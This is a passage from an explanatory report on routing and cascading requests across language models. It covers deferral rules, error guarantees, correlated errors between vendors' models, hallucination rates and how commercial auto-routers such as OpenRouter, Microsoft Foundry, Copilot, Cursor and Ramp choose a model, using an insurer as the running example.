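Real models overlap much more. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-J was right and GPT-4 wrong on about 6% of the gold headlines they tested, so adding GPT-J to GPT-4 could gain at most six points. Their three-model cascade gained 1.5. On a reading-comprehension dataset, GPT-3 was right and GPT-4 wrong on 13% of the questions. GPT-3 was also the best single model there, even though GPT-4 was newer. This suggests that cascades do best when nobody knows in advance which model is stronger. If one model is better at nearly everything, a cascade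 can save money but not improve accuracy.

### Why the first model's confidence may not be enough

A simple rule escalates whenever the cheap model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, proved that the best possible rule also depends on the strong model. It escalates request $x$ when

$$\eta_2(x) - \eta_1(x) > c$$

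where $\eta_1(x)$ and $\eta_2(x)$ are the chances that the cheap and the strong model are right, and $c$ is the cost of the second call, in the same units.

Suppose the cheap model has a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly. The first depends on an exclusion clause, which the strong model reads correctly 90% of the time. The second is about two policy documents that contradict each other, and the strong model also has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A rule based on the cheap model's confidence treats the two questions alike, but the best rule escalates only the first.

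The cheaper model's confidence is enough to decide which requests to escalate when lower confidence means a larger gain from escalating. This holds, for example, if the stronger model is equally accurate on every request. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence worked very well when both models were competent generalists, and then created three situations in which it failed.

These tests used image classifiers, not language models. In one, the second model was a specialist trained on all of ImageNet's dog pictures but only 2% or 4% of the others. The confidence rule kept sending it pictures of other things, on which it did worse than the first model. In another, some categories had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on those and escalating was a waste. In the third, some categories were rare in training but common in testing. The larger model handled the rare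 categories better, but the confidence rule couldn't account for this.

The best rule is impractical because it requires the strong model's confidence, which the system can't observe without calling that model, and this defeats the purpose of the cascade. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, whether the second would do better. Their method beat plain confidence in all three situations. But in a variant where the specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, one version of the network fitted its training data closely but did badly on new pictures.

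Bouchard tried the same idea on language models, training some scores to predict whether the next model would do better and others to predict only whether the current model was right. When the scores used embeddings of the request and answer, predicting the benefit of escalating added 1.3 to 2.7 points of accuracy on four of five benchmarks. But the scores that predicted the benefit beat the best untrained token-probability score by at most 0.7 points, and did slightly worse on two benchmarks. An insurer whose strong model is a generalist can probably start with token probabilities. If it escalates to a specialist, such as a model trained on medical billing codes, it has much more reason to train a score to predict the benefit.

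### How many models a cascade needs

Bouchard built cascades from a pool of eight models, ranging in price from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and tested them with nine scores on five benchmarks covering maths, coding, general knowledge and factual recall. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard searched for the models and thresholds to use on half the questions, then tested the choice on the other half. Bouchard repeated this for 50 random splits.

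Cascades of up to two models were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model affordable on the same budget. This isn't a gain over the strongest model, which may exceed that budget. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, the cheapest model got 4.4% right and GPT-4o got 38.2% at about 50 times the cost. A customer with half the money needed to send every request to GPT-4o can still send it some. Part of the gain comes from splitting requests this way, so even random escalation would achieve some of it.

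Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. This is a little surprising, because an extra stage can save a lot in theory. Elbakoury and colleagues describe three models that cost 1, 2 and 100 units. The cheapest handles 10% of requests and the middle one 80%, leaving 10% for the most expensive, so the average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.8. Without the cheapest model, its requests go to the middle one, which answers them correctly. But the checker rejects those answers, so the requests go on to the most expensive model and the average cost rises to 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 22.

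Longer cascades have more thresholds to tune, so they overfit the tuning data more easily. This explains only part of Bouchard's result. Even when the search and the test used the same questions, which removes the penalty for overfitting, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget on four of the five benchmarks.

The scores seem to matter more. Bouchard simulated scores that depended only on whether the current model was right, with an AUROC of 0.9, higher than that of any real score. With these scores, adding a third model gained between 0.44 and 1.07 points on four benchmarks, but still nothing on the coding benchmark. The gain disappeared when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for every model, even though the AUROC was still 0.9.

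A formula from the same paper shows why. For two models, the accuracy that a score adds over random escalation, averaged over all possible escalation rates, is

$$\pi_1(1-\pi_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right) - \pi_2(1-\pi_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the accuracies of the cheap and strong models, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the score's AUROCs for their respective answers. With the two-level score in the worked example, the first term is 4.5 points and the second is 1.5, so the average gain is three points, compared with six at the 25% escalation rate. A score that mostly detects hard questions raises both terms, because it escalates requests that the strong model will also get wrong.

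Adding models helps when the score identifies questions that the current model has failed but a later model can answer. With today's token-probability scores, the insurer would do better to improve the score than to add a third model. A third model could still help at a particular budget, since Bouchard's main results are averages over many budgets.

### Putting a bound on the error rate

Several recent methods for choosing a threshold offer a guarantee about future errors, which tuning on past data does not. They choose the threshold using a *calibration set* of labelled requests held out from training.

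Joshi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies*, start from a default policy, such as always using the cheap model, and change it as little as possible. For each request, a score estimates how much a switch to a fallback would reduce the chance of an error, which is the same difference that appears in the best deferral rule. The method switches when the score reaches a threshold. It picks the highest threshold, and so the fewest switches, for which

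$$\frac{\text{errors on the calibration set} + 1}{n + 1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration requests and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate that the business will tolerate. The added 1 treats the next, unseen request as if it were an error. With 999 calibration requests and a limit of 5%, the threshold may allow at most 49 errors.

The expected error rate on new requests is then at most $\varepsilon$ if the fallback never makes an error and the new requests are *exchangeable* with the calibration requests, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change any probabilities. No language model meets the first condition, but a human might if the insurer decides that "a colleague will call you back" never counts as an error. Joshi and colleagues ran a test on chest X-rays in which the fallback was to order more tests, which could never count as a serious mistake. With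 a limit of 2%, they switched 6% of cases to more testing and cut serious mistakes from 4% to 2%.

The guarantee is weaker if the fallback can fail, because a switch may then replace a right answer with a wrong one. The expected error rate can exceed the limit by an amount that shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$. Even this weaker guarantee requires that the requests are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the fallback's own error rate is below the limit, and that higher scores go with larger benefits from switching.

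Joshi and colleagues tested this version with Qwen3-4B as the default and Qwen3-32B, running in its slower reasoning mode, as the fallback. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The error rate matched the limit in each case:

| Error limit | Requests switched | Switched if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 78% | 91% |
| 30% | 48% | 63% |
| 35% | 25% | 36% |

The method used 12% to 19% less computation than random switching. These limits are far too loose for an insurer, but the fallback was wrong 23.4% of the time, so a 5% limit was probably unachievable at any threshold. The researchers don't claim to have verified that their theorem's conditions held. Their score also used internal states of both models, which requires open weights and at least a partial run of the large model on every request.

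Unlike a cascade, *RACER* (Hao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) picks a set of models before any of them answers, then combines their answers by vote. It bounds a different kind of error, guaranteeing that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of requests get a set with no model that answers correctly. RACER also adds an imaginary "null" model to the pool, and when no real model can answer, a set that includes the null model counts as correct. The guarantee again requires exchangeable requests.

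This guarantee does little to ensure that the customer sees a right answer, because the wrong models in the set can outvote the right one. RACER also declines to answer only if the set contains no real models. If the set contains the null model and two real models that are both wrong, the customer gets a wrong answer, but this counts as a success under the guarantee. On CMMLU, a Chinese-language benchmark, Hao and colleagues showed that RACER kept its risk below a 10% limit, but its final answers were right only 48% to 51% of the time. Voting still helped overall. Across four benchmarks, the best version averaged 62.1%, compared with 60.9% for the best router without RACER and 57.1% for the best single model.

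*Conformal Cascade* (2026) applies a similar guarantee to an actual cascade. Each model produces a set of plausible answers, and the request escalates unless the set contains exactly one. With $K$ models, the final set includes the true answer with probability at least $1 - K\alpha$, so the guarantee weakens with each added model. If $\alpha$ is 2.5%, the probability is at least 95% with two models and at least 90% with four. The paper contrasts this with C3PO, an earlier method that needs no labelled answers but limits only the chance of overspending.

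### When the requests change

All these error guarantees are proved only for the mix of requests and models represented in the calibration set, so they fail under *distribution shift*, when that mix changes. For example, the insurer might issue new policy terms in January, start selling dental cover or attract customers who write in another language. A vendor might also update the cheap model.

Suppose that after the new terms take effect, the cheap model's accuracy on accepted answers drops from 92% to 84%, while its token probabilities stay as high as before. The cascade still escalates 25% of requests and still costs $0.007. If the strong model performs as well as before, overall accuracy falls from 89% to 83%, no better than random escalation was before the change. This drop would not show up in the gateway's figures for cost, speed or escalation.

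The insurer can also cause a shift itself by adding a cache that reuses old answers for similar questions. The common questions then stop reaching the cascade, leaving the unusual ones. Elbakoury and colleagues therefore advise testing a router on the requests the cache doesn't answer.

A guarantee can also hold on average and fail for a particular group. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that meets a 1% error limit because it is right on 99% of requests, yet is wrong on every question about one type of drug interaction. The insurer can calibrate separately for each type of request, but it needs enough labelled examples of each, and there may be few for second knee operations.

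To detect a shift, someone has to check a fresh random sample of the answers that the cascade accepted. In a sample of 200, the insurer should expect about 16 errors before the new policy terms and 32 after them, a large enough difference to notice. The insurer can then use newly labelled requests to set a new threshold.

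## Asking several vendors' models to answer or check the same request

A cascade calls a second model only when the first answer looks doubtful, so a wrong answer that looks right reaches the customer unchecked. A business can catch some of these mistakes by having another vendor's model also answer every important request, or review the first model's answer. This costs more, and it works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

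### Votes, syntheses and critics

In a *vote*, several models answer the request separately and the gateway returns the most common answer. Voting is easy when the answer is a number, a category, or yes or no. With free text, the gateway has to recognize that "20 sessions" and "up to twenty visits" are the same answer, but that "20 sessions per condition" may be a different one.

A *synthesizer* is another model that reads all the answers and writes a single reply. It can combine the session limit from one answer with an exclusion clause from another. But it can also introduce new errors, follow two wrong answers over a right one, or hide a contradiction that the customer should know about.

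A *critic* reads one model's draft and corrects it. This takes two calls, while getting three answers and a synthesis takes four, but the critic can't start until the draft is finished. A fluent draft may also lead the critic to repeat the draft's mistake. The insurer can avoid this by having the other vendor's model answer without seeing the draft, then comparing the two answers.

### Model Council and Critique

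Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council in February 2026 for subscribers to its most expensive plans. According to the company's help page *What is Model Council?* (Castellano), each question goes to three models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a synthesizer merges their answers and points out where they agree and differ. Perplexity justified the feature with internal data showing that models' strengths vary by task, which makes it hard for users to know which one to pick (Design Compass, 2026). That is a reason not to rely on one model for everything, but it doesn't show that the combined answer is better than the best of the three.

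Researcher, the research agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot, has two features that use both GPT and Claude, called Critique and Council. In Critique, GPT writes a report and Claude makes a second pass meant to improve its structure and completeness and tie key statements to citations. Critique is the default once a customer's administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. Council gives the same question to separate GPT and Claude agents and adds a summary comparing their reports.

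*Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, reports a test of Critique on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks in ten domains. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research, with a standard error of 1.9. The post also gives this as a 13.88% gain, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. Microsoft supplied the score for its own product and took its rivals' scores from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

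A gap of that size is unlikely to be luck, but the comparison is between two companies' entire products, which may differ in their search tools, prompts and models as well as in whether they use a critic. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* presents the result as evidence that multi-model systems are better than single-model ones. A fairer test would compare Researcher with Critique, without it, and with GPT reviewing its own draft. If GPT's review helped as much as Claude's, the gain would come from having a review at all rather than from using a second vendor's model.

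### Why shared mistakes limit the benefit

The chance that two models are both wrong is

$$P(A \text{ wrong}) \times P(B \text{ wrong, given that } A \text{ is wrong})$$

Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of coverage questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of the questions. If the second model is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%.

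Adding more vendors doesn't necessarily solve this. The table shows how often a majority vote gets a yes-or-no question wrong when each model is wrong 10% of the time. In the last column, every model gets the same 5% of questions wrong, and the models err independently on the rest.

| Models voting | Vote wrong, independent errors | Vote wrong, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
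| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |

With shared errors, the vote can never do better than 5%, however many vendors the insurer pays.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Estimates of its reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

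Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

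Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

Some pairs failed together much more often than average. Version 8 failed 323 times, and version 20, which came from the other university, failed on every one of those inputs. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one. Many other pairs never failed together. Choosing programmers from different universities therefore did not guarantee that they would make different mistakes.

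About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The students also named similar parts of the problem as the hardest. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove one-off slips while leaving common misconceptions in place. The same could happen with language models, since vendors test heavily before release and the mistakes that remain may be the ones their models share.

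The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers. Knight and Leveson concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misdescribing it. The method is attracting interest again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce.

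### How often language models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared mistakes in existing leaderboard data. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM. For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong.

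| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | If wrong options were picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company agreed on their errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. The fitted equation predicts about 74% agreement even for two models from different companies, if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average. An insurer that buys the two best models may therefore get two that make the same mistakes.

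Choosing models from different vendors also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests themselves. The random baseline assumes models are equally likely to pick any wrong option, which is rarely true. If the answer key is wrong, the study counts accurate models' agreement on the true answer as a shared error. But the researchers found a similar pattern when they had 20 models from five companies rate how well resumes fitted job descriptions. The models tended to depart from human ratings in the same direction. The correlation between these departures averaged about 0.65 for pairs of models from different companies. Such ratings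 are subjective, so a departure isn't always an error.

These figures measure how often two wrong answers match, not how often two models are wrong on the same question. Two router tests from 2026, described earlier, give a minimum for the second rate. In Lee's test of 14 recent models, Claude Opus 5 missed 49 of 294 questions, and every model in the pool missed 20 of those. Any other model in the pool, used as a checker, would therefore have missed at least 41% of the questions that Opus got wrong. In LLMRouterBench's flagship pool, GPT-5 was wrong 34% of the time and all 13 models were wrong 14.3% of the time, so the minimum is 42%. A few of these questions may have faulty answer keys, but the assumption that half of a model's errors are shared looks realistic.

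Shared errors also weaken critics. Kim and colleagues had models judge each other's answers by marking an answer right whenever it matched the judge's own. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own mistakes. This effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. The judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. This suggests choosing a critic that comes from a different vendor and is at least as strong as the model it checks. A weaker critic could easily replace right answers with wrong ones.

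### Several models or several tries with the best one

Asking several vendors' models can also be less accurate than asking only the best one, because the weaker models can outvote it. Suppose a strong model is wrong 5% of the time and two weaker ones are each wrong 20% of the time, all independently. On yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among the three is wrong 5.6% of the time, so the insurer would do better to use the strong model alone.

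Two studies of synthesizers reached different conclusions about mixing models. *Mixture-of-Agents*, a 2024 paper by Junlin Wang and colleagues, arranged six open-weight models in layers. Each model received all the answers from the previous layer, and a final model wrote the reply. The system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge chooses between each answer and a reference answer, so the test doesn't directly measure whether answers are correct.

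The comparison did not show whether the gain came from using different models or just from combining many answers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, a 2025 paper by Wenzhe Li and colleagues, tested this with Self-MoA, which combines several answers from the best model. Self-MoA scored 6.6 points higher than the mixed group on AlpacaEval 2.0, and 3.8 points higher on average across benchmarks that included general knowledge, code reasoning and mathematics. The paper attributes this to the quality of the answers being combined, which heavily affects the result and usually falls when weaker models are added.

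That penalty is probably smaller now. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) scores Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59 on the Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark. A business can therefore combine two vendors' models without losing much quality. But models this accurate may share more of their errors, so the gain from combining them could be small too.

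Asking one model the same question several times can correct errors that vary between attempts, but the insurer needs a different model or a person to correct an error the model makes every time. Before paying for a second vendor, the insurer should use its own questions to compare one answer from each vendor's model with two answers from its best model, at the same total cost.

### Models that guess and models that abstain

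Vendors' models also differ in what they do when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields that include business, law, health and software engineering. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none:

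$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The following month, Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, even though only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly. So a model that answers many questions correctly can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer.

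The rate alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a customer would see, because a knowledgeable model has fewer occasions to guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published figures gives these approximate results for every 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or none | Share of right answers among right and wrong |
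|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |

Which model should answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable is the best choice by a wide margin. Carbon overtakes Fable when the harm is about three times the good, and Argon becomes the best choice at about four times. For a coverage question that could leave a customer with a large bill, the insurer might well prefer the model that leaves half the questions to a human.

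A model that rarely guesses is also a more informative checker. Argon is usually right when it commits to an answer, so when it contradicts another model's answer, that deserves more attention than a contradiction from a model that guesses more, which may be just another guess. Argon gives no full answer to half the questions, but that can be useful as well, because those may be the obscure questions that the other model is more likely to get wrong. The insurer's prompt has to allow "I don't know", since demanding a yes or no every time would make Argon guess, and the gateway has to record "I don't know" as an abstention.

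These rates apply to particular releases and settings, not to all of a vendor's models. OpenAI's rate rose by nine points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high. Vendors' own figures can change even faster. Fortune (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% on launch day, after what OpenAI described as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. An insurer whose documents already contain the answers should also run its own test, because AA-Omniscience measures what a model remembers, not how well it reads a policy.

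### What agreement and disagreement are worth

Suppose two models answer the insurer's yes-or-no coverage questions separately and each is wrong 10% of the time. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, which gives these results:

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| The models disagree | 18% of questions | 10% of questions |
| Wrong answers among those they agree on | 1.2% | 5.6% |
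| Share of the first model's errors that disagreement reveals | 90% | 50% |

Even when the models share some errors, agreement lowers the chance of a wrong answer from 10% to 5.6%. This is useful but still far from near-certainty. Disagreement is much more informative about an individual request, because the first model is wrong in half of those cases, compared with a tenth of cases overall. If a person reviews only the requests where the models disagree, the insurer catches half of the first model's errors by checking a tenth of the questions.

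Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. If the insurer asks for the number of sessions and the relevant clause as well as a yes or no, two models that are both wrong may give different details. If 60% of joint errors matched, as in HELM, 3.4% of agreed answers would be wrong, and disagreement would reveal 70% of the first model's errors. Agreement is weaker evidence when the question contains a common trap or when both models rely on the same faulty document.

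Some older safety systems use disagreement in this way. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310's slat and flap controls, which run two different programs and disconnect if their outputs differ by too much. A Swedish railway system turns its signals red when its two programs disagree. Each system has a safe state to fall back on, so it doesn't need to determine which program is right. For the insurer, the safe state is telling the customer that an employee will call back. A synthesizer that merges conflicting answers into one confident reply would hide the disagreement, so the gateway should compare the original answers before merging them.

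The insurer also has to check some of the answers on which its models agree, because comparing the models can't reveal errors they share. In a sample of 200 agreed answers, it should expect two or three mistakes if the models err independently and about 11 if they share half their errors. This method works only when errors are fairly common. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can establish that separately written versions fail independently.

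## How commercial platforms choose a model for each request

A business can buy a router as a service instead of building one. The customer selects "Auto" instead of naming a model, and the platform picks a model for each request. Most of these products are less than two years old, and their makers keep changing how the products work.

### OpenRouter's Auto Router

OpenRouter rebuilt its Auto Router twice in the second half of 2026. In June, according to OpenRouter's documentation page *Auto Router*, Not Diamond, the company whose router finished last on RouterArena, chose the model. By September, OpenRouter was instead using a classifier to sort each request into one of about 30 task types, such as debugging or customer support. The router then ranked the models in the customer's price band by their share of OpenRouter customers' total spending on that type of task over the past seven days.

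Spending is an unreliable measure of quality because it depends partly on price. If two models each handle half of all customer-support requests and one costs twice as much per request, the more expensive model gets two thirds of the spending and ranks first. Customers may also keep paying for a model that gives wrong answers if they haven't noticed the errors.

The current version, which OpenRouter documented in November, first removes any model that the customer's restrictions rule out. A fast "decision model" then rates eleven aspects of the request, including the kind of task, its difficulty, whether speed matters and whether more thinking would help. The router weighs these ratings against current prices and benchmark results, then picks a model and an amount of reasoning. It rarely changes models mid-conversation, because the new model would have to process the whole history again at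 full price.

Customers can allow or exclude particular models and choose a low, medium or high cost tier. Each reply includes the name of the model that answered, and customers can request a record of the candidate models and the reason for the choice. OpenRouter charges no fee for routing, but its new default costs more per task than the old one, so a customer who changed nothing may get a bigger bill. The router's poor score on LLMRouterBench dates from before both rebuilds.

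### Microsoft's quality bands

Microsoft's model router, part of its Foundry platform, predicts how good each model's answer to a prompt would be. In Quality mode, it picks the model with the highest predicted quality, whatever the price. In Balanced mode, the default, it picks the cheapest model whose predicted quality is within a narrow band below the best (Microsoft's example is 1% to 2%). Cost mode widens the band to about 5% or 6%.

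This rule treats the insurer's two example questions differently from the price-weighted rule described earlier. The small, medium and large models had predicted chances of 0.96, 0.98 and 0.99 of getting the opening hours right. With a 2% band, Balanced mode picks the medium model, and with a 5% band, Cost mode picks the small one. For the question about the second knee operation, the predictions were 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, so every mode picks the large model because no other prediction falls within either band. The price-weighted rule gave that question to the medium model at $\lambda = 0.05$. Choosing within a band never gives up a large gain in accuracy to save money, as long as the predictions are right.

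Microsoft trains the router on hundreds of thousands of examples of tasks including question answering, coding, maths and summarization. Its documentation doesn't define "quality". Each response includes the name of the model that produced it. Microsoft charges for prompts sent through the router.

Customers can restrict the router to a subset of models, and new models then join only if the customer adds them. Otherwise, the pool changes automatically. InfoQ (2026) criticizes this arrangement because most teams will never have changed the setting. A changing pool also affects how long a prompt can be. Microsoft guarantees only the smallest text limit of any model in the pool, and a longer prompt succeeds only if the router happens to pick a model that can handle it. The insurer, whose prompts are long, should choose a subset of models that can all handle them.

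### Copilot and Cursor

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, started with a much simpler automatic mode called Auto. In December, GitHub (2025) described Auto as choosing a model by current availability, which helped users avoid rate limits. GitHub's *Auto model selection now routes based on your task in VS Code* (2026) announced a second criterion, the complexity of the task. A month later, GitHub's documentation page *About Copilot auto model selection* still listed task-based routing for only one code editor, VS Code, while Auto in other editors used the older system.

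Copilot charges each model against a user's allowance at a different rate. In May 2026, Auto could choose only models at or below the standard rate, so it could not send even the hardest problems to the most expensive models. Users on paid plans get a 10% discount for choosing Auto, and they can hover over a response to see which model wrote it. Administrators can block models. GitHub may also give users on individual plans models it is still evaluating, unless they turn this off.

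Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI agents, launched a new router in July 2026. Cursor trained it on more than 600,000 live requests to maximize user satisfaction, which Cursor infers from what a programmer does next. Moving on to another feature counts strongly in the model's favour, and correcting the agent counts strongly against it. A programmer who moves on without noticing a bug therefore counts as satisfied. Cursor also measures how much of the generated code stays in the project over time, which should reveal some of those bugs.

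Cursor advertises savings of up to 60% with its router, but the savings depend on the model used for comparison. In Cursor's own measurements, one commit (a saved set of code changes) cost $6.76 in the router's Intelligence mode, $7.34 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $12.69 with Claude Fable 5. Intelligence mode was 47% cheaper than Fable but only 8% cheaper than Opus. Balance mode cost $4.63 per commit.

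Cursor users choose among three modes, Cost, Balance and Intelligence, and Enterprise customers can also block models. By default, Cursor hides which model answered in the Balance and Intelligence modes so that users judge results on "their own merit rather than by model name," but administrators can choose to show the model's name.

Some users dislike this secrecy, which predates the new router. In *Why does Cursor still have an 'Auto' model?*, a forum thread started by Artemonim, one programmer refused to use Auto for real code without knowing which model had written it. Another pointed out that users need the model's name to compare quality or trace a decline. In a different thread, *Which models are behind Cursor Auto mode?*, a user had expected Opus on complex tasks, and Cursor's staff asked for request numbers to look up the model in their logs.

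### Perplexity and Ramp

Perplexity gives the least detail about how it chooses a model. According to its page *What advanced AI models are included in my subscription?*, "Best" mode is optimized for "speed, browsing, and accuracy" and selects the ideal model for each query. The page doesn't explain how Perplexity measures accuracy or whether users can see which model was chosen. Subscribers can also pick a model themselves.

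Ramp, which sells software for managing company spending, opened its Router to the public in August 2026. Ramp's *Introducing Router.com* describes four strategies:

- **Flex tier** keeps the customer's chosen model but uses the vendor's discounted service when it is running as fast as the standard one.
- **Shadow models** sends a sample of live requests to a second model for comparison, while the first continues to answer users.
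- **Benchmarks** ranks models by up to three benchmarks, weighted by the customer, and uses the highest scorer for that workload.
- **Switchyard**, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, keeps routine steps of a long task on a cheap model and sends harder ones to a stronger model.

In one of Ramp's own coding runs, Switchyard used OpenAI's cheaper Luna model for 58 steps and the stronger Sol model for the last five. According to Ramp's *Cost-efficient routing*, only the Flex strategy is on by default, so customers who don't change the settings keep the same model. The log records the model, vendor, service tier and cost of every request.

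Ramp advertises average savings of 40%, but the data behind the chart on its home page show costs falling from 100 to 70, a saving of 30%.

### Accuracy and safety as criteria

| Platform | What the automatic mode uses | What the customer can set | Is the answering model shown? | Is factual accuracy a criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Task, difficulty, speed, price, benchmarks | Allowed and excluded models, cost tier | Yes | Indirectly, through benchmarks |
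| Microsoft Foundry | Predicted quality, price | Mode, subset of models | Yes | Indirectly, through predicted quality |
| GitHub Copilot | Availability, and task complexity in VS Code | Blocked models | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Cursor | Task type, complexity, predicted satisfaction, price | Mode, and blocked models on Enterprise plans | Hidden by default | Not mentioned |
| Perplexity | Speed, browsing, accuracy | A fixed model instead of Best | Not stated | Yes, but undefined |
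| Ramp | Speed of each service tier, benchmarks or difficulty, depending on strategy | Strategy, benchmarks and their weights | Yes, in the log | Only if the customer picks a benchmark that measures it |

None of the six platforms documents a criterion for how much harm a wrong or misused answer could do. Microsoft comes closest, recommending Quality mode in a blog post for "high-stakes domains like legal, healthcare, or finance." However, the mode applies to everything sent to one deployment of the router, so if the insurer wants Quality mode for coverage questions and Cost mode for opening hours, it has to separate the questions itself and send them to different deployments. For work with compliance requirements, Microsoft's documentation recommends calling a specific model directly.

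### Stripe buys OpenRouter

In August 2026 the payments company Stripe announced that it had agreed to buy OpenRouter, but did not give a price. The New York Times reported $7.5 billion and Axios more than $8 billion (Dina, *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter, reportedly $7.5bn+*, 2026). Investors had valued OpenRouter at $1.3 billion a few months earlier, according to Semafor's *Stripe agrees to acquire OpenRouter for $8 billion* (2026). Stripe announced on November 10 that it had completed the purchase (Stripe Japan, *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了*, 2026).

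OpenRouter had 8 million users and 400 models in May, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (Mills, 2026). In its announcement of the sale, OpenRouter reported over 10 million developers and companies, who together send more than 10 trillion tokens a day. These figures include customers who name a specific model and never use the Auto Router.

Mills argues that routing could threaten leading AI developers' profit margins by making their models interchangeable. The five most popular models on OpenRouter at the time were all open-weight or open-source. Meta was reportedly building a competitor called Switchboard, partly to cut its own AI costs.

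### ChatGPT's router, from launch to rollback

ChatGPT's router chose only among OpenAI's own models, but it is the best-documented case of a router designed to serve conflicting aims. OpenAI introduced it in August 2025 with GPT-5, which combined a fast model with a *reasoning model* that works through a problem at length before answering. According to the GPT-5 system card, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness.

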